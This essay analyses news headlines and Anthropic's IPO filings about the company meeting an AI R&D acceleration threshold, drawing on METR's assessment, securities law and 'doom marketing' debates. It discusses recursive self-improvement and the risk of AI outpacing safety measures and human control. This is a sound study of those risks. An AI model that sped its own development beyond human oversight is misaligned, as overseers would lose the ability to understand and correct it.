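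The cliff is also a poor comparison because Anthropic doesn't see recursive self-improvement only as something to avoid. Anthropic wrote in June that AI able to build itself could bring "enormous good for the world" in science and healthcare, but that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. ITHome said the company sees both an opportunity and a hidden risk. Mowshowitz reads closing the loop as the core of the business plan. Anthropic was most worried about a version without meaningful human supervision, and "dangerously close" leaves out that condition.

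"Incontrôlable" ("uncontrollable") is the headline's largest exaggeration. According to Huamani, Anthropic said in September that people might find AI systems harder to understand and control if models sped up the work of building new ones. In the first amendment, Anthropic wrote that it was considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in control. This suggests that it thought losing control was possible but avoidable, whereas the headline presents loss of control as inherent to recursive self-improvement.

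### What the opening lines correct

Below its headline, *Anthropic met en garde que son IA Claude est dangereusement proche* corrects one of the headline's mistakes by describing the company, rather than Claude, as "en train de se rapprocher dangereusement" ("in the process of getting dangerously closer") to creating an AI that can build itself. This is nearer to "as we approach", because it describes movement and attributes that movement to Anthropic. A reader could conclude that Claude as it existed that day wasn't the AI in question.

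Developpez.com again attributed the danger to Anthropic and again left out "may". It put "IA capable de s'auto-construire" ("AI capable of building itself") in quotation marks, which makes it look like Anthropic's wording. In the amendment's passage about its safety policy, Anthropic used the drier "what has been termed 'recursive self-improvement'". The article's opening lines then explain recursive self-improvement as the stage at which an AI is intelligent enough to do this work itself. That is close to Anthropic's strict definition, which the filing supports least, so the gap between the headline and the filing is even wider.

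Another French journalist, writing on the same day about the same amendment, did much better. Imperatrice (2026) wrote *Anthropic pense approcher d'un tournant majeur dans l'IA* ("Anthropic thinks it is approaching a major turning point in AI") for the technology site Numerama. The headline continued "mais pourrait ne pas le voir venir" ("but might not see it coming"). "Pense" ("thinks") attributes the belief to the company, and "approcher" ("approach") is Anthropic's own verb. Numerama added in its summary that future models could soon considerably speed up the development of their successors, and that safety measures might fall behind. The article therefore kept the filing's uncertainty, its reference to future models and the danger it actually described.

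Imperatrice's headline has weaknesses too. "Turning point" is vague, and a company that announces an approaching turning point has, to some extent, seen it coming. Anthropic created this tension by using an acceleration it expected as an example of its failure to notice accelerations. But a reader who saw only this headline would have correctly learned that Anthropic expected a large change and doubted its own ability to detect it.

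Developpez.com identified the threshold more accurately in a later article about METR's eleven-week investigation. The headline, which begins *L'automatisation du développement de l'IA par Anthropic inquiète les chercheurs*, reports that the company had passed "son propre seuil d'alerte" ("its own alert threshold") for AI acceleration as early as July. "Alerte" suits a measure that METR itself called an early warning. But the headline states as fact what METR had only found plausible, that the July models had crossed the threshold.

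It also refers to "une accélération doublée" ("a doubled acceleration"), but METR estimated that the rate of progress had doubled. A car that goes from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour has doubled its speed, but its acceleration may not have doubled. The article's summary correctly reports that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved twice as fast as a year earlier.

### Headlines the filing would support

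For NewsBytes, the strongest accurate headline depends on the version. The claim "Anthropic may have achieved recursive self-improvement" is 54 characters long. From the first amendment, the site could have written:

> Anthropic may soon meet AI acceleration threshold

From the second amendment, it could have written:

> Anthropic meets AI acceleration threshold, citing future models

"Meets" is as strong as Anthropic's own "have met", and "citing future models" signals that the acceleration may not have fully arrived. That phrase also avoids saying that Anthropic relied only on forecasts, since the determination's wording leaves open whether it did. The second headline is 63 characters, slightly longer than the original claim. An editor who wanted to mention recursive self-improvement could do so in a subheading, with room to explain that the threshold is meant to catch its beginnings.

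Developpez.com had much more space, and could have kept the acceleration, the danger and the link to recursive self-improvement:

> Anthropic avertit que l'IA pourrait bientôt accélérer fortement les progrès de Claude, au risque de devancer les mesures de sécurité, et dit se rapprocher de l'auto-amélioration récursive

In English, this is "Anthropic warns that AI could soon sharply accelerate Claude's progress, at the risk of outpacing safety measures, and says it is getting closer to recursive self-improvement". It is shorter than the original. "Soon" now applies only to the acceleration, as it did in the amendment, and the danger is the one Anthropic described. The headline is still alarming without "dangerously", because it reports a company telling investors that its product might improve faster than it can make it safe.

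## Was the disclosure a warning, a legal precaution or promotion?

Reporters covering the amendments also had to choose whether to introduce a sentence from a filing with a verb such as "warned", "admitted" or "touted", each of which attributes a different motive to the company. Commentators have read Anthropic's statements about AI risk as compliance with securities law, as advertising and as sincere alarm. Outsiders can't see Anthropic's motives, but they can check how well each reading fits the timing and wording of the disclosure and the evidence from elsewhere.

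### What securities law required

A prospectus is supposed to give investors "all relevant material information" they need to decide whether to buy, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Comment and Review Process*. US courts treat a fact as material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. They weigh the probability of an event that may never happen against the size of its effects, so even an unlikely event can be material.

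Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue for damages if a registration statement contained a false statement of material fact when it took effect, or omitted a material fact needed to keep the rest from misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated the facts reasonably, but the company cannot. Congress has shielded many forecasts by listed companies from lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings.

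Anthropic had good reason to treat the threshold as material. Its safety policy commits it to delaying development and deployment in some circumstances, which could cost it a great deal of revenue. The pace of its research had also become an issue for investors. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reported that Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, urged the company before its listing to put off the sale until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development. Levine's office helps manage the city's pension funds.

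The law also helps to explain the edit of 2 November, when Anthropic changed "may not identify" an acceleration to "in the past not identified". US courts have let shareholders sue over risk factors that described something as a possibility when it had already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed such a claim, under a related law, against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned of security problems in general terms without mentioning a privacy flaw it had already found. Anthropic's October wording had the same weakness, and a careful lawyer would have asked for the change that Anthropic made a week later.

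Legal caution could also explain the timing of the second amendment. On 5 November METR wrote that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text, so it probably knew about this finding in advance. Once an outside evaluator had published that view, "may imminently meet" would have been hard to defend in a document that was about to take legal effect. This is an inference from the dates, but it doesn't assume an unusual motive.

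Disclosure law required Anthropic to tell investors about a determination once it had made one, but doesn't explain why it made one at all. The company could have kept writing that it was still assessing the data, which was true, and a lawyer interested only in reducing risk might have preferred that.

A statement made for legal reasons can still be informative. Investors can sue over false statements as well as omissions, which gives a company a reason to be accurate. Mowshowitz called S-1s "mostly repetitious boilerplate" but added that "the parts that count still count". Other companies can copy a general warning about AI into their own prospectuses, and the headline of Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* suggests that Anthropic's may become a precedent. But another company couldn't copy a statement about meeting a particular threshold in its own policy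 unless it had done the same.

### What the SEC's letters could show

SEC staff's correspondence with Anthropic may eventually show whether they asked for any of these changes. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), staff can ask a company to revise or add to a disclosure, and the company generally answers each comment in a letter. The SEC publishes the letters from both sides no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect. Anthropic (2026) gave 18 November as the effective date in its announcement of the share price. Allowing for Thanksgiving, the letters can't appear before 17 December.

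The most useful letter would be one in which staff quoted the October warning and asked whether Anthropic had ever missed an acceleration. That would suggest the company made its edit in response to the question. Staff may also have commented on the draft that Anthropic submitted confidentially in June, so reporters will need to read the earlier letters too.

The letters may also contain nothing about the threshold. SEC staff choose which parts of a filing to examine, and they finish many reviews without comment. If they never raised the subject, the change must have come from Anthropic or its advisers, whose motive could have been legal caution, concern about the technology or both. The letters could show who prompted an edit, but they are unlikely to show why Anthropic decided it had met the threshold, because that was a decision under its own policy and not a question for the SEC.

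### The charge of "doom marketing"

Months before the November disclosure, critics had accused Anthropic of using fear to sell its products. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), published on 13 June, defined "doom marketing" as hyping products "as so good that they're bad". It did so in response to Anthropic's essay on recursive self-improvement, in which the company also suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown in AI development.

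The essay's timing encouraged suspicion. The Miami Herald noted that Anthropic had confidentially submitted its draft registration statement on 1 June, three days before the essay appeared. In *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, Tom's Hardware asked whether the essay was "marketing hype and bluster", and took the hidden message to be that faster AI development needs more computing power.

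The blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* quotes a more specific criticism from Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology. Newport noted that Anthropic favoured a slowdown only "if it were possible", and implied that it would have to keep going as long as the "least cautious" developers did. Many people had understood the essay as a call for a worldwide pause. Newport called the strategy "doom trolling". The objection has some force, because a company gives up little by issuing a warning that commits it to nothing.

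Other readers took the essay more seriously. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank, called it "arguably the most important development" in an eventful month for the company. Fortune concluded that "whatever its motivation", Anthropic believed time for serious deliberation was running short. In a post quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". Mollick's view is more plausible than either extreme, since people often advertise things they believe in.

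The case for promotion is in one way stronger for the S-1 than for the essay, because a prospectus exists to sell shares. Anthropic told investors in the first filing that AI would transform the economy more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet had, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). An investor who believed this might welcome the news that Anthropic's research was speeding up. Mowshowitz read the same filing as tying the company's success against its rivals to closing the loop, so investors could see a faster loop as evidence that the business plan was working. *RSI Is the New AGI* also quoted the technology analyst Michael Spencer, who observed that investors had already put the latest very large seed rounds into startups focused on recursive self-improvement.

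The sale went well, too. In the second amendment, which contained the determination, Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78. Eight days later it priced 980 million at $83. The sale totaled $81.3 billion, about $17 billion more than the planned number of shares would have brought in at $78. This shows at most that the determination didn't frighten enough investors to spoil the sale. Quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, which is enough to explain strong demand.

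Anthropic also presented the determination in a way that would make little sense as advertising. It put the statement among the risk factors, apparently made no separate announcement, and replaced "dramatically accelerated progress" with a much duller phrase.

A September article on the site The State of AI argued more broadly against the promotion theory, saying that underwriters don't want alarming headlines before a share sale and that companies spend money suppressing them. The article was about public remarks on extinction by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Its argument applies only partly to the filing, because a company has more control over its prospectus than over an employee's remarks. The argument still suggests that alarm has a commercial cost, which the phrase "doom marketing" leaves out.

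A more useful test, suggested by Newport's objection, is whether Anthropic gave anything up. It did when it delayed training its next model, a substantial sacrifice for a company with close competitors. But Rojas reported the delay after the shares had begun trading, so it is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would have behaved before the sale.

### The opposite complaint

Mowshowitz thought that if Anthropic was trying to sell fear, it was doing so badly. Two days after the first filing, he wrote that the company wanted to claim a great mission while trying to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". He thought it was downplaying the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and treating alignment problems mostly as ordinary engineering difficulties.

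The passage on existential risk, which ABC News quoted, shows what he meant. By beginning "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", Anthropic told investors that people were worried without stating whether the company shared their concerns. It then made the danger conditional on AI systems lacking appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, so readers could conclude that the problem was one for careless developers.

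ABC News emphasised the opposite about the same document, saying that Anthropic had devoted an "unusual amount of attention" to risk, by its count about 90 of roughly 300 pages. Both descriptions can be accurate, because ABC News was measuring how much Anthropic had written about risk and Mowshowitz was judging how plainly it had done so. Mowshowitz also wrote in November that full recursive self-improvement, if it came within a year or so, would be likely to kill everyone. Almost any prospectus would seem to play down the danger to someone who holds that view.

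His article also predates both amendments, so it can't settle what Anthropic was doing in November. The August risk report contains a better-documented example of understatement. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under twofold, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it also called it "plausible" that the overall speed-up was already more than twofold.

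METR criticised the public version for understating the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". "Less than two" was literally true and matched Anthropic's best guess, but a reader would naturally have taken it to mean that a doubling was still some way off, when the company thought it might already have happened.

METR had found a similar fault in May, when it reviewed the February risk report and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the way the questions were asked. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could automate research completely.

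These reports give little support to the theory that Anthropic exaggerates its progress to frighten people. In August, when the company was already preparing its share sale, it had a private estimate close to a doubling and chose to describe it less dramatically. But the reports also fit poorly with the view that Anthropic was purely raising the alarm, since it could have done so more clearly three months earlier.

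### What METR found inside the company

Whether a warning is sincere is a separate question from whether it is based on fact. The best outside evidence on the facts is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, between the two amendments.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. The team interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staffing and employee surveys.

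METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a checkable answer. The main measurement used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the result depended a good deal on how METR analysed the data.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
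|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

The 1.4 figure is the most important reason for caution. Bot Mutiny reported METR's suggestion that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

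METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's September figures, in which Claude led 26% of model research and development under human supervision, are consistent with a growing role for AI. But Anthropic decided what counted as "leading", and AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster the whole project is moving.

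Estimates from staff are weaker evidence still. Cotra mentioned informal reports from Anthropic employees that internal models made them about twelve times as productive, and said this fitted well with her own estimate of roughly ten. There is good reason not to rely on that agreement. In its comments on the February survey, METR cited earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

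The redactions limit how far readers can check the assessment. METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted the supporting material. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its outside judgement therefore rests on better evidence than readers can see, though METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

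The redactions fit more than one motive. A company that wanted to impress investors might have published its most striking evidence of acceleration, and one that wanted to warn the public would also have had a reason to publish it, but Anthropic put commercial confidentiality first.

### Why METR's "twice as fast" is not the policy's doubling

METR compared recent progress with a fixed period, March 2024 to October 2025. Under the policy, Anthropic must compare recent progress with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended pace it has observed without such help. METR's baseline could be faster or slower than those in the policy.

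Claude was already writing some of Anthropic's code during METR's nineteen-month baseline period, especially after February 2025. If this sped up research, the baseline was faster than it would have been without AI, and METR's estimate of the speed-up is too low for the purposes of the policy. But the policy also calls for a comparison with Anthropic's best sustained run without AI, which may have been faster than the average over the baseline period. In that case METR's estimate would be too high.

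It also matters how much of the speedup AI caused. Suppose the earlier pace was 1, the current pace is 2, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without that contribution, the pace would now be 1.2. The current pace is about 1.67 times that, which is short of a doubling. If AI had also been helping in the earlier period, the pace without AI would be lower than 1.2 and the ratio would be higher. METR called its 80% a guess, so the calculation can't show that Anthropic was below the threshold, but it does show that "METR found a doubling" and "Anthropic has observed the doubling in its policy" are different claims. That difference may help explain why Anthropic relied on what it expected.

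News reports simplified METR's finding further. AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. It clearly attributed this to an independent group, but did not mention that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks. The omission is reasonable in a one-sentence summary, but research also involves choosing problems and judging unclear results, which METR's measurements cover much less well.

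### Could the acceleration stall?

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica noted. A warning about acceleration would matter less if such a bottleneck were close. Sceptics of the June essay had expected bottlenecks. *RSI Is the New AGI* quoted Matthew Barnett, co-founder of MechanizeWork, who saw "data and compute bottlenecks" in the way of recursive self-improvement, and Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA, who thought it would take longer than Anthropic expected.

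These objections are compatible with METR's findings. A shortage of data or computing power that has not yet slowed anyone down would not show up in measurements of past progress, and a company could double its pace for a year and still be far from AI that builds its successor alone.

### Which explanations fit together?

The disclosure could have been both a legal precaution and a warning. Anthropic may have disclosed the determination because the law required it, while also believing that the danger was real. The danger is part of what would make the disclosure legally necessary. If Anthropic had thought that a loss of control and a delay to its models were both impossible, the threshold would have mattered much less to investors.

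The disclosure could have been promotion as well as a warning or a legal precaution. The same acceleration could increase both the company's value and the risks from its models, so one sentence could attract some investors and worry others. But the stronger charge, that Anthropic invented the acceleration to help the sale, doesn't fit the evidence. METR had seen internal data and found a speed-up, and it complained that Anthropic had made too little of it in the August report.

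The disclosure also seems to have been more than a routine precaution. Companies list remote dangers to protect themselves, and the October text could be read that way, but by 10 November Anthropic was reporting a decision it had taken and an acceleration already under way.

Journalists don't need to settle the question of motive to choose accurate words. Different verbs suit different parts of the amendments.

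| Verb | Where it fits | Where it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "Disclosed" or "told investors" | Every new statement | Nowhere, although it gives little sense of the danger |
| "Admitted" | Anthropic's statement that it had missed an earlier acceleration | The determination, which was not a confession of failure |
| "Warned" | Safety work falling behind, or people losing sight of what AI systems are doing | The determination by itself, which reports a decision |
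| "Determined" | Anthropic's conclusion that it had met the threshold | Any claim that Anthropic had found recursive self-improvement |
| "Touted" or "boasted" | None of the passages on the threshold | All of them, unless a reporter has evidence of the motive |

"Warned" is the verb most likely to mislead, because its accuracy depends on what follows it. "Anthropic warned that its safety work might not keep pace with its models" is a fair account of the filing. "Anthropic warned that it had met a threshold" makes an administrative decision sound alarming and leaves the danger unclear.

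Reporters can explain their doubts about the disclosure in a sentence, without making claims about what Anthropic's executives were thinking. A reporter who suspects promotion can mention that Anthropic published the determination in the same document as its price range, nine days before its shares began trading. One who thinks the company is being too reassuring can mention that it kept most of METR's best evidence out of public view.
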